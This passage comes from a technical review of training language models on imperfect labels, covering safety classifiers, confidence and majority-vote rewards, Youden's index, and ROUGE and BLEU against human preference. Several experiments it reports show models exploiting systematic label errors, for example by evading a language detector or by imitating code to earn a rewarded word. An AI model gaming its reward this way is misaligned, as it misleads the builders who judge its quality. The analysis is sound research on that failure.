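The general label did not make the model safer, even though the classifier's training data included safety examples. Xu and colleagues suggest that the label combines too many qualities, and that some replies labelled good were unsafe. Adding unsafe replies as bad examples often made the model incoherent, perhaps because it learned what to avoid without learning what to write instead. Training on a single stock reply produced a model that scored almost perfectly on safety but used the reply far too often.

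### What people find in replies that pass

Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, use a classifier without turning its probability into a label. Their model has a second output layer, trained on labelled examples, that estimates for each possible next token the probability that the text will belong to the desired class. The model chooses tokens according to

$$P(x_t) \propto P_{\text{LM}}(x_t)\,P_{\text{class}}(x_t)^{\gamma},$$

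where $P_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary next-token probability and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the classifier. For example, suppose two tokens have ordinary probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the classifier gives them 0.1 and 0.9. With $\gamma = 1$ the products are 0.06 and 0.36, so the second token becomes six times as probable as the first. The classifier's opinion counts in proportion to its confidence.

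Arora and colleagues tested their model's safety with a separately trained classifier and also asked people to judge 150 replies from each model, and the people were much stricter than the classifier.

| Model | Safe according to the classifier | Safe according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.7% | 54 of 150 (36%) |
| DIRECTOR | 90.3% | 107 of 150 (71%) |

Both measures show a large improvement, about 30 percentage points by the classifier and 35 by the human ratings. But the classifier must have labeled many replies safe that people considered unsafe. People rated 64% of the original model's replies unsafe, and the classifier must have missed at least 24.7 points of these, or 39% of the unsafe replies. For DIRECTOR, it must have missed at least 19 of 28.7 points, or 66%. These figures are rough because the human samples are small and the classifier's percentages cover the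 whole test set.

A likely reason for the increase is that the two classifiers were trained on similar examples. DIRECTOR would then mainly avoid the unsafe replies that the second classifier could recognise, and most of the remaining unsafe replies would be ones that this classifier misses. If so, a safety classifier's error rate on the original model's replies underestimates its error rate on the fine-tuned model's replies.

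The totals show only the net difference between the classifier and the human raters. If the classifier also flagged some harmless replies, it must have passed more unsafe ones than that difference. It may wrongly flag harmless text that shares words with abuse, such as a reply that quotes an insult to object to it.

### The entailment classifier

A classifier that is accurate at its own task can also give the wrong labels if the builder needs it for a different task. Valjakka and colleagues included an entailment classifier in their comparison of 900 answers with human labels. The classifier, which has 11 billion parameters and was fine-tuned on six collections of sentence pairs, estimates the probability that the reference answer implies the model's answer. With a threshold of 0.5, it rejected nearly all the answers.

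| Model that wrote the answers | Acceptable answers rejected, threshold 0.5 | Acceptable answers rejected, threshold 0.01 | Unacceptable answers accepted, threshold 0.5 | Unacceptable answers accepted, threshold 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 155 of 166 (93%) | 62 (37%) | 1 of 134 (1%) | 32 (24%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 175 of 186 (94%) | 91 (49%) | 3 of 114 (3%) | 31 (27%) |
| Mistral-7B | 138 of 147 (94%) | 34 (23%) | 2 of 153 (1%) | 57 (37%) |
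| All | 468 of 499 (94%) | 187 (37%) | 6 of 401 (1%) | 120 (30%) |

The classifier tests whether an answer is faithful to the reference, which rules out any unsupported addition. It is therefore correct to give "Paris, the capital of France" a low probability when the reference is just "Paris". As a label for factual correctness at this threshold, it makes 474 errors, compared with 401 for labelling every answer good. Someone who used the rejected answers as negative examples would be training a model against 863 answers, 54% of which were acceptable.

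Lowering the entailment classifier's threshold to 0.01 cuts its errors to 307, still more than the 258 for ROUGE-L. The comparison favours the classifier, because Valjakka and colleagues chose 0.01 using the same answers on which they counted its errors, but tested ROUGE-L's thresholds on separate answers. They tried no thresholds between 0 and 0.01.

The counts at the two thresholds also show how far the probability is from a calibrated estimate of correctness:

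| Entailment probability | Answers | Acceptable to the human annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 468 | 187 (40%) |
| From 0.01 to below 0.5 | 395 | 281 (71%) |
| 0.5 or above | 37 | 31 (84%) |

Answers with higher scores are more often acceptable, so the classifier provides some information. But 71% of answers in the middle group were acceptable, whereas fewer than half would have been if the scores were calibrated.

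### Confidence and majority vote

The cheapest judge is the model being trained. Some methods reward a response according to how confident the model was while writing it. One such reward, self-certainty, comes from *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) by Zhao and colleagues. It is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\text{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big),$$

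where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response, $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence and $U$ gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The reward is zero if the model considers all next tokens equally likely, and it grows as the model concentrates its probability on a few of them. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the response is correct.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, compare this reward with two others based on the model's own probabilities. They prove that, in an idealised model, training on any of the three lowers entropy, a measure of how spread out the next-token probabilities are. Training makes the model more certain, but improves accuracy only where the answers it is more certain of are also more likely to be correct.

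Majority voting produces a binary label instead. The model answers a question several times, and each response gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is the most common one and 0 otherwise. A checker that only compares strings will split the votes for "1/2" and "0.5", so correct responses can get a 0, as they can with exact match.

Suppose a model answers "1887" to the Eiffel Tower question 60% of the time and "1889" the other 40%. The vote will usually favour 1887. In the idealised update that Zhang and colleagues use for their proofs, each step multiplies an answer's probability by an exponential of its reward and then rescales. The odds of the majority answer after $k$ steps are therefore

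$$\frac{0.6}{0.4} \times e^{\eta k},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. With $\eta = 1$, the model gives the wrong year 99.6% of the time after five steps. If the correct answer had started at 60%, the same process would have made the model almost always right.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) concludes that confidence rewards and majority votes both sharpen the model's initial preferences, which helps if those preferences are mostly right and does harm if they are mostly wrong.

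Average accuracy can hide the harm. If a model has one question of each kind, its average accuracy stays at 50%, but it can no longer answer the first. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), describes an experiment with this pattern. Across three models, training on majority votes lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and gained it for only 0.7%, while the accuracy of a single attempt stayed level or rose.

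### Why a wrong vote can give mostly correct rewards

Gupta and Joshi describe another experiment in which the majority answer was correct for only 37% of questions at the start of training, yet 92% of the individual rewards were right. Wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so most of them don't match a wrong majority and correctly get a reward of zero.

Suppose ten attempts give "15" twice and eight other answers once each, and one of those eight is correct. The vote goes to "15", so both copies of "15" wrongly get a reward of one and the correct answer wrongly gets zero. The other seven answers rightly get zero, so 70% of the rewards are right, but training reinforces only wrong answers. The 92% figure is therefore less reassuring than it seems, although the correctly assigned zeros do help steer the model away from other mistakes.

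This protection weakens as the model becomes more certain, because more of its responses then match the wrong majority answer. Gupta and Joshi report that in one of He and colleagues' runs, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps while the average reward kept rising.

### Early gains and later declines

Zhang and colleagues trained three Qwen models on mathematics problems with the three confidence rewards, using GRPO. The models had not been through instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. Their scores generally rose for about 20 steps and then fell, in some cases below where they had started. For Qwen2.5-3B, most of the early gain was in format. The evaluation required the answer in a marked box, and these are the counts for a test of 500 problems:

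| Training step | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

The paper gives the last total as 235, but its breakdown adds up to 261, and the totals for right and wrong answers appear to be swapped. By step 20 the model had learned to put its answers in the box but solved no more problems than before. By step 40 it solved 30 fewer than at the start, and better formatting barely offset the loss.

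Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to overconfidence. Words such as "but" and "wait", which often introduce a second thought, became less frequent during training, falling from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 steps in Qwen3-1.7B. The drop fits their explanation but does not prove it, because the frequency also fell during the early steps, when scores were rising.

Instruction-tuned models gained little or nothing. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues blended the weights of a base model with those of its instruction-tuned version. Blends with up to 15% of the tuned model improved clearly, while a blend with 20% barely did. The blends that improved also started with higher entropy, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that these methods work on models that begin uncertain. But a tuned model probably also follows the required format already, so it may have less easy improvement left to make.

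Every method of this kind that He and colleagues tested showed the same rise and fall. The timing of the collapse depended mainly on the model's initial preferences, and much less on engineering choices. Gupta and Joshi report that even the most stable settings collapsed by about 1,000 steps. They also describe conflicting results for self-certainty. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, scores from a fixed copy of the model became exploitable near step 100, while scores from the current model remained usable for all 150 steps. In longer runs by other groups, training on the current model's scores collapsed too.

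Training on a small set of problems is safer. He et al. found that models trained on small, specialised datasets avoided collapse even when all their initial majority answers were wrong. Majority voting is therefore better suited to test-time training, in which a model trains on the questions it has to answer. In one such experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, rose from 12.9 to 40.2.

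However, results with that model need a control. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on another mathematics test, while rewards based on correct answers improved it by 29.1. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo2 models, or made them worse. One proposed explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen many of the test problems. A gain on this model is therefore weak evidence that confidence or a majority vote identifies correct answers. The concern extends beyond one experiment, since of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family.

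A few outside checks can make self-generated labels much more reliable. In one study in the survey, a majority answer counted only if a program could verify a formal proof of it. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 over nine tests, compared with 35.56 when trained on the correct answers. Another group obtained correct answers for just 20% of the problems, which prevented collapse when they chose the problems deliberately but not when they picked them at random.

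## What wrong labels do to training

Labels that are sometimes wrong can still train a model if acceptable responses get good labels more often than unacceptable ones do. When the errors are random, how well training works depends largely on the size of that difference. But overlap metrics consistently mislabel the same kinds of response, and a model can learn which kinds those are.

### How much of the signal survives

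Let $t$ be 1 for an acceptable response and 0 for an unacceptable one. Let $a$ be the false acceptance rate (the share of unacceptable responses labelled good) and $r$ the false rejection rate. Suppose for now that the chance of an error depends only on $t$. An unacceptable response then gets a label of 1 with probability $a$, and an acceptable one with probability $1-r$. One formula covers both cases:

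$$\mathbb{E}[\text{label} \mid t] = a + (1-a-r)\,t.$$

The constant $a$ is the same for every response, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average. What remains is the truth multiplied by

$$J = 1 - a - r,$$

which statisticians call Youden's index. Perfect labels have a $J$ of 1. At $J = 0$ both kinds of response get good labels equally often, so the labels carry no information about quality. Below 0, training reinforces the unacceptable responses.

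GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If a share $s$ of the responses is acceptable, a share $q = a + Js$ gets a good label. The average advantage of acceptable responses then exceeds that of unacceptable ones by

$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}},$$

as Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show in *Rate or Fate?*. The table applies these formulas to the 300 answers by Llama-3-8B that Valjakka and colleagues had labelled by hand.

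| Label | $a$ | $r$ | $J$ | Difference in GRPO advantage | Good labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.01 | 100% |
| ROUGE-L, tuned threshold | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 67% |
| Entailment classifier, threshold 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 92% |

Both labels have a positive $J$, so under the random-error assumption both would push the model in the right direction, though weakly. In theory, dividing by the standard deviation partly offsets this weakness for the entailment classifier. But the classifier accepts only 4% of answers, so if every answer had that chance of being accepted, a group of eight would contain no good label 72% of the time, and the model would learn nothing from those groups.

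A label with a higher $J$ isn't better for every training method. A builder who filters training answers might prefer the entailment classifier, because 11 of the 12 answers it accepts are acceptable, although using it would mean discarding the other 288.

These values come from answers to many different questions, whereas GRPO compares answers to the same question. Suppose a label accepts every answer to an easy question, for which 90% of answers are acceptable, and rejects every answer to a hard question, for which 10% are acceptable. With equal numbers of answers to each, $a$ and $r$ are both 0.1 and $J$ is 0.8. But every answer to the same question gets the same label, so the labels give GRPO no training signal. ROUGE-L could have a similar problem, because the length of the reference affects the score of every answer to a question. The 0.34 may therefore overstate the useful signal.

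It also depends on a threshold tuned to human labels. At the usual threshold of 0.3, ROUGE-L's false rejection rate was at least 80% in the worst setting, so $J$ there was at most 0.2.

### Random errors in practice

Rad and colleagues treat each response as a single choice and derive how the share of acceptable responses changes during GRPO training. In the simplest case, with one kind of good response and one kind of bad,

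$$\frac{ds}{d\tau} \;\propto\; \frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}\; s^2 (1-s)^2,$$

where $\tau$ is training time. If $J$ is positive, $s$ rises towards 1 however noisy the labels are, and noise changes only the speed. If $J$ is negative, $s$ falls towards 0. A question that the model never answers correctly ($s=0$) stays unsolved even with perfect labels.

The prediction that noise only slows training depends on there being no penalty for drifting from the starting model. With such a penalty, training settles where the reward and the penalty balance, so noise that weakens the reward lowers the final accuracy. Noise also leads to a worse model when training stops after a fixed number of steps.

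Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems. They ran unit tests on each program and then flipped some of the results at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems. These are averages over five runs of 1,410 steps:

| False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | $J$ | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
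| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Results change sharply at $J = 0$, and a $J$ of only −0.1 eliminated nearly all of the model's ability. The runs were too short to show whether training on noisy labels would eventually have matched training on clean ones.

False acceptances did more harm than false rejections at the same $J$. Rad and colleagues relate this to their formula for late training, but that formula predicts the opposite order. Early training explains the result better. At an accuracy of 12.8%, the advantage formula gives a difference of 1.56 with false rejections alone and 0.68 with false acceptances alone. The two differences are equal at an accuracy of 50%, and above that false rejections do more harm. So there may be no general answer to which kind of random error is worse.

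Some models tolerate a lot of random noise. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained models on 57,000 math problems with PPO. They reversed every reward for a random share of the questions, so that wrong answers earned 1 and right answers 0. Qwen-2.5-7B started near 5% on a test of 500 problems and peaked at 75.85% with correct rewards. With 40% of questions reversed ($J = 0.2$), it peaked at 72.02%. At 50%, training failed, as the theory predicts for $J = 0$. But Llama-3.1-8B fell to zero with 30% reversed, where $J$ is 0.4 and the theory predicts slower progress.

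Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to how well each model could already reason. This is supported by another of their experiments, in which they rewarded Qwen for using any of 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, without checking its answers. Its score peaked at 70.21% before its responses grew too long to finish. Much of the gain evidently came from bringing out an ability the model already had, so the 72% is weak evidence that a model could learn something new from labels that are wrong 40% of the time.

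Results from other research teams vary widely. Gupta and Joshi describe one study in which reversing the labels for up to 15% of whole response groups lowered performance by less than 2 points, while reversing them for 10% of individual responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Lv and colleagues had expected errors on individual responses to do less harm, reasoning that they would only make rewards sparser. In another study, random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study used a drift penalty but left out clipping, a standard limit on the size of each update, and restoring clipping recovered about 6 points.

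The damage from wrong reference answers depends on where they come from. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports good results after random changes to 60% of the reference answers in a mathematics dataset. At 90%, the model did worse than one trained on a single correct example. A randomly altered number rarely matches anything the model writes, so for most of these questions every sampled answer probably received zero reward, which produces no gradient. Gupta and Joshi describe a harsher test that used the model's own mistakes as the wrong references, so the model could earn a reward for repeating them. Average accuracy fell by 1.5 points with 10% of references wrong and by 9.8 with all of them wrong.

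There is less evidence about learned scores on open-ended tasks. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B with reward models that were 85%, 75% and 65% accurate at telling helpful responses from unhelpful ones. Half the responses were helpful, so the reward models' good-or-bad labels would have a $J$ of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. GPT-4o then judged the trained models. The one trained with the 85% accurate reward model had a net win rate of only 4% over the one trained at 75%, but about 25% over the one trained at 65%. The least accurate reward model also gave scores bunched around 0.5, so its errors may not be the only cause of the larger gap.

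### Errors that a model can learn

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is actually good or bad, not on the question or the wording. A systematic error depends on a property of the response, such as its format, its length or a particular word. Random error rates stay constant during training, but systematic error rates can change because the model can learn to write more or fewer responses with that property.

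Egashira and colleagues compared the two on long sums of decimal numbers, where a program can always determine the truth. They used a variant of GRPO with four responses per question, and trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with one kind of error at a time. Afterwards they tested each model on 500 new sums:

| Errors in the training label | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
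| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random: rejects 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Random: accepts 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula layout | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects right answers that lack that layout | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true sum | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing a word common in polite replies | 64.3% | 54.3% |
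| Accepts anything containing a word associated with programming | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, although when the label rejected half of OLMo's right answers, the model was still well behind at the end of training. Systematic false rejections also delayed learning. The model first learned to avoid the rejected layout, and after that most of its labels were correct.

The most extreme test rejected every response that a language detector classified as English. At first this rejected nearly all right answers, so $J$ was close to zero. If the rejections had been random at that rate, the models would have learned extremely slowly. But the models occasionally wrote something that passed, and training reinforced it. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo learned to write text that the detector misclassified. The false rejection rate then fell quickly and both models got better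 at arithmetic, though later than with correct labels. Egashira and colleagues point out that a model can't improve in a subject where the label rejects every answer.

Systematic false acceptances were much more harmful. When the label accepted near misses, almost every response passed by about step 50. The rewards in each group were then identical, and learning plateaued well short of the accuracy that correct labels produced. The third outcome, collapse, occurred when the accepted word belonged to a way of answering that was usually wrong. The models imitated computer code rather than just inserting the programming word into their normal solutions. They made up the code's output and lost the ability to add.

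To predict which outcome will follow, Egashira and colleagues average the true advantage (the one that perfect labels would give) over the set $S$ of responses that have the rewarded property:

$$C = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y \in S} A^*(y).$$

A positive $C$ means that responses with the property are better than average. Each of 51 OLMo training runs accepted any response that contained a particular three-word phrase. Common phrases with a positive $C$ tended to produce plateaus, and common phrases with a negative $C$ tended to produce collapse. Rare phrases with a negative $C$ usually died out, because rewards for correct answers made them less frequent. Two phrases had nearly the same $C$ but different initial frequencies. The run for the phrase in 5.9% of initial responses ($C$ = −0.14) ended with a true reward of 0.89, while the run for the phrase in 12.8% ($C$ = −0.13) ended with 0.02.

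Initial error rates are therefore poor predictors of the result. In one test, Egashira and colleagues limited near misses to sums on one side of the true answer. This removed some false acceptances, but both models did worse than with the full range, probably because the label now rewarded consistent over- or underestimation.

False acceptances still harmed training when the label also rejected correct answers in a common format. The broader pattern also held for a 32-billion-parameter model. An instruction-tuned model did worse than the base models when the label accepted near misses, and it collapsed at all but the strictest tolerance. It could already get close to the right sum, so rewarding closeness did little to train it to be exact.

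But some false acceptances are hard to exploit. When the label accepted wrong answers whose length fell in a certain range, most runs were only delayed, except when the range was wide or near 300 tokens, about the length the model's answers would have reached anyway. Errors that occurred only half the time also did much less damage. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of programming tasks in which faulty tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points while accuracy on new problems changed by 0.20. The model did not learn to produce more of the wrong programs that passed. They conclude from the studies they survey that the kind of error mostly determines whether training slows, stalls or collapses, and the error rate determines how much harm it does within each case.

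### Errors in KTO and DPO

Most of this evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps writing new responses, whereas KTO and DPO usually train on a fixed set. Few experiments seem to have deliberately added errors to KTO's labels, but its formula shows how random errors would affect the first update.

At that point every good label pushes a response up with a strength proportional to $\lambda_D$, and every bad label pushes one down in proportion to $\lambda_U$. The average push on an acceptable response is therefore proportional to

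$$(1-r)\lambda_D - r\lambda_U.$$

If the weights are equal, this is negative whenever $r$ exceeds one half. With the entailment classifier's labels, KTO would start by pushing down acceptable and unacceptable answers alike, even though $J$ is positive. If the builder instead balances the totals, so that $\lambda_D q = \lambda_U(1-q)$, the average pushes (in units of $\lambda_U$) become

$$+\frac{J(1-s)}{q} \ \text{ on acceptable responses}, \qquad -\frac{Js}{q} \ \text{ on unacceptable ones.}$$

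The direction of the update now depends only on the sign of $J$, as in GRPO, so the weights affect more than the imbalance they are meant to correct. This holds only for the first update and only if the labeling errors are random. Because there are so few good labels, each one would carry 24 times the weight of a bad one.

For DPO, the corresponding error is a pair with the preferred and dispreferred responses swapped. If this happens with probability $\epsilon$, both error rates equal $\epsilon$ and $J$ is $1-2\epsilon$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a corrected loss that subtracts the expected contribution of the swapped pairs:

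$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l) - \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)}{1-2\epsilon},$$

where $y_w$ is the response marked as preferred and $y_l$ the other. The denominator is $J$, so the correction magnifies the noise as $J$ shrinks and is undefined when half the pairs are swapped. The guide gives 5% to 20% as the usual range for human preference data, while *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) puts the possible share of wrong labels above 20%.

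In one experiment, randomly swapping the preferred and rejected responses in 20% of the training pairs removed almost half of the gain from training. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained Mistral-7B with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no frozen copy of the model. The model's length-adjusted win rate on an instruction-following test was 17.1% before this training, 32.1% after training on the original pairs, and 25.1% after training on the pairs with swaps.

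They also swapped pairs according to length to favour shorter responses, which is closer to what an overlap metric does. For this test they trained a smaller model, Pythia-2.8B, and measured how well it distinguished preferred responses from dispreferred ones. Once at least 20% of pairs were swapped, Dr. DPO, a method designed to withstand wrong labels, did worse than plain DPO. A correction designed for random errors may therefore give worse results than no correction when the errors depend on length.

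### What this implies for overlap labels

Overlap metrics make systematic errors, and if they reject a model's long correct answers, the model can learn to write shorter ones. By analogy with the rejected layout and the rejected language, these false rejections may teach brevity more than they prevent learning. This is a problem if users want explanations, but the model can still learn which answers are right.

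A model can learn to avoid false rejections only if some of its correct answers already pass and it keeps writing new ones. A model trained with KTO on a fixed dataset can't try a shorter answer and have it relabelled. When a false rejection comes from a missing synonym or a wrong reference, even a model that writes new responses can avoid it only by happening to produce the stored wording.

The more serious risk is probably that overlap metrics accept wrong answers that share words with the reference. Accepting "23 episodes" for "24 episodes" is much like accepting a sum within 10% of the true one, and training on near misses left both models far below what they could have achieved. A model could also learn to pass by listing several guesses. If most responses in a group pass, the label no longer favours the correct ones, and if the easiest way to pass usually produces a wrong answer, the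 model could get worse.

Both conclusions are inferences from arithmetic problems with artificial errors. The search agents trained on F1 are a partial counterexample, because their clearest failure was not answering. Still, the conclusions make the case for a strict threshold depend on whether the model writes new responses during training. If it does, and some of its correct answers are short enough to pass, a higher threshold replaces labeling errors it might exploit with ones it can learn to avoid. A model trained on a fixed dataset can't avoid those errors by changing its responses.

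## How overlap scores compare with human preference

For a summary or an open-ended request, people often find it easier to choose the better of two responses than to judge whether a single response is acceptable. Researchers therefore show people pairs of responses and count how often the preferred one also has the higher metric score, where guessing would give 50%. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) found that ROUGE did little better than guessing, whereas *BLEUBERI* reports that BLEU matched human preferences almost as often as two strong reward models did.

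### Summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon and colleagues studied whether training on human preferences produces better summaries than imitating human-written ones. They used Reddit posts, with each poster's own summary as the reference answer. Paid labellers compared pairs of summaries to provide data for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The test used pairs of summaries written by the same model, so a metric could not do well just by giving higher scores to the better model. The table shows how often each method chose the same summary as a labeller. The supervised models were trained only to imitate reference summaries.

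| Method of choosing | Supervised model, Reddit | Model trained on human feedback, Reddit | Supervised model, news articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another labeller | 70.8% | 60.4% | 66.9% |
| Reward model | 69.7% | 62.3% | 66.5% |
| The longer summary | 56.9% | 55.8% | 62.4% |
| Higher ROUGE | 56.9% | 49.9% | 55.2% |

ROUGE was no better than length on the supervised model's Reddit summaries, and it was seven points worse than length on news.

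No metric could match labellers 100% of the time, because labellers disagree with one another. If a share $p$ of labellers would prefer the first summary in a pair, and $d = |p - \tfrac12|$, then two independent labellers agree with probability $\tfrac12 + 2d^2$. A metric that always chose the majority's favourite would match a single labeller with probability $\tfrac12 + d$. An agreement rate of 70.8% between labellers means that $d^2$ averages 0.104, so the average of $d$ must lie between 0.208 and 0.322. The best possible metric would therefore match a labeller between 71% and 82% of the time. The reward model's rate was just below that range. ROUGE's improvement over guessing was between a fifth and a third of the best possible improvement.

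On summaries from the model trained on human feedback, ROUGE's agreement with human preferences fell to chance. These pairs were harder to judge, since labellers also agreed with one another less often. That is probably only part of the reason, because agreement for length fell by only about one point on the same pairs, and the reward model still did much better than chance.

Labellers also preferred this model's summaries to the human-written references about 70% of the time, so a summary could get a lower ROUGE score by improving on the reference. People preferred summaries from the models trained on human feedback to those from the supervised models, but the models trained on human feedback had slightly lower average ROUGE scores.

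The news references, which were bullet-point highlights from news websites, also had problems. Labellers gave them an average of 5.54 out of 7, compared with 6.23 for copying the first three sentences of the article. Stiennon and colleagues examined 20 cases in which the copied sentences won by at least three points. In 13 of them the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article.

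### Choosing summaries by ROUGE

Agreement on ordinary pairs does not show what happens when a program actively searches for high scores. Stiennon and colleagues tested this without any training. They sampled $N$ summaries of a post from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, kept the one with the highest score, and asked labellers to compare it with the reference. A larger $N$ means stronger selection. The KL divergence between the selected summaries and the model's ordinary ones is

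$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N},$$

which is 1.2 for the best of 8 and 6.6 for the best of 2,048, the largest number they tried.

Selecting by ROUGE did not consistently improve the summaries. Quality peaked at a smaller $N$ than with any of the reward models, and the peak was substantially lower. As $N$ increased past the peak, quality fell much faster than with the reward models.

Reward models also fail eventually. When Stiennon and colleagues trained a model too hard against an early reward model, the predicted preferences became negatively correlated with people's actual preferences. Where one reference summary described a man who wanted to learn gymnastics, the overtrained model's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Even so, training against the learned reward improved the summaries more before quality fell than training against an overlap metric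 did.

### Chatbot answers and BLEU

In *BLEUBERI*, Yapei Chang and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about overlap metrics. They used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people give two chatbots the same prompt and vote for the better answer. After dropping ties and very short or very long texts, they drew a random sample of 1,000 conversations and filtered it to 889 prompts for the main comparison. The dataset has no reference answers, so they had other language models write them.

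| Method of choosing | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| The longer response | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini-2.5-Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference by Claude-3.7-Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references by strong models | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

The paper gives two figures for the larger reward model, 75.6% in the introduction and 77.6% in the results section. Chang and colleagues did not correct the discrepancy in the version they prepared for NeurIPS. With 889 pairs, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points. BLEU therefore clearly beats length, but it could trail the larger reward model by anywhere from a negligible amount to several points.

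ROUGE-L and BERTScore also did well, agreeing with users about as often as BLEU did when each metric had one reference written by Claude. Averaging BLEU and a reward model's score, after putting both on the same scale, worked better than using either alone, so the two evidently make somewhat different mistakes.

Two of the paper's examples suggest that BLEU picks up matches in format and specific details. In one, a user asked whether some investment advice was fraudulent and wanted the answer in JSON, a structured data format, with fields for the reasoning and the verdict. Both chatbots correctly called the advice fraudulent, but only one used JSON. The reference was also in JSON, so that chatbot's response shared more word sequences with it and scored 0.087, against 0.027 for the other. In the second example, a user asked for the world's population in 2000, with the answer in both Ukrainian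 and English. The language headings and the figure 6.1 raised the preferred answer's score.

### Reference quality, length and subject

Similarity to a reference means little unless the reference is good. With references from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model (the lowest row of the table), BLEU agreed with human preference less often than choosing the longer response did.

High-quality references did not guarantee close agreement with users, however. Gemini-2.5-Pro was one of the strongest reference models, but its references were on average 4.5 times as long as the responses, compared with 1.6 times for Claude's. Across the reference models, agreement with users tended to fall as this length difference grew (a correlation of −0.78). Chang and colleagues suggest that the unmatched word sequences in long texts obscure the useful signal.

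BLEU's brevity penalty may be a more direct cause. Take two responses of 100 and 120 words that match the reference equally well, word for word. Against a 160-word reference, the longer response scores

$$\frac{e^{\,1-160/120}}{e^{\,1-160/100}} = e^{0.27} \approx 1.3$$

times as much as the shorter one. Against a 450-word reference it scores $e^{0.75}$, or about 2.1, times as much. A very long reference thus turns BLEU partly into a measure of length. The brevity penalty is still useful, since neither the penalty nor the matching of word sequences agreed well with users when Chang and colleagues tried them separately.

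They also compared subjects, using 18,219 conversations, each with one reference by Claude. BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code, and did poorly on mathematics and reasoning. They attribute the poor results to equivalent expressions that are written differently, which also make rule-based checkers fail. BLEU also splits equations into words badly, which may make the problem worse.

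### Why the two results differ

The 56.9% and 74.2% figures are not directly comparable. Stiennon and colleagues' pairs came from one model at a time, so the differences within each pair were often small. Chatbot Arena usually pairs different chatbots, and Chang and colleagues removed the pairs on which users had no preference. Both choices make the better response easier to identify.

But easier pairs do not explain everything, because they should help every method. The reward model beat length by 12.8 points on the supervised model's Reddit summaries, and the two reward models beat it by a similar 11.6 and 12.5 points on the chatbot answers. The overlap metric's lead over length grew from zero to 9.1 points, so something must have helped that metric in particular.

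The references are the likeliest explanation. A similarity score favours the response that is closer to the reference, which may not be the better one. As a crude illustration, suppose that quality is a single number, that the two responses have qualities $a < b$, and that the reference has quality $r$. The better response is closer to the reference only if

$$r > \frac{a+b}{2}.$$

Similarity to a reference ranks two responses correctly if the reference is better than both, and backwards if it is worse than both. Real texts differ in many ways besides quality, so ROUGE's agreement with human preference fell to chance on the best Reddit summaries rather than far below it.

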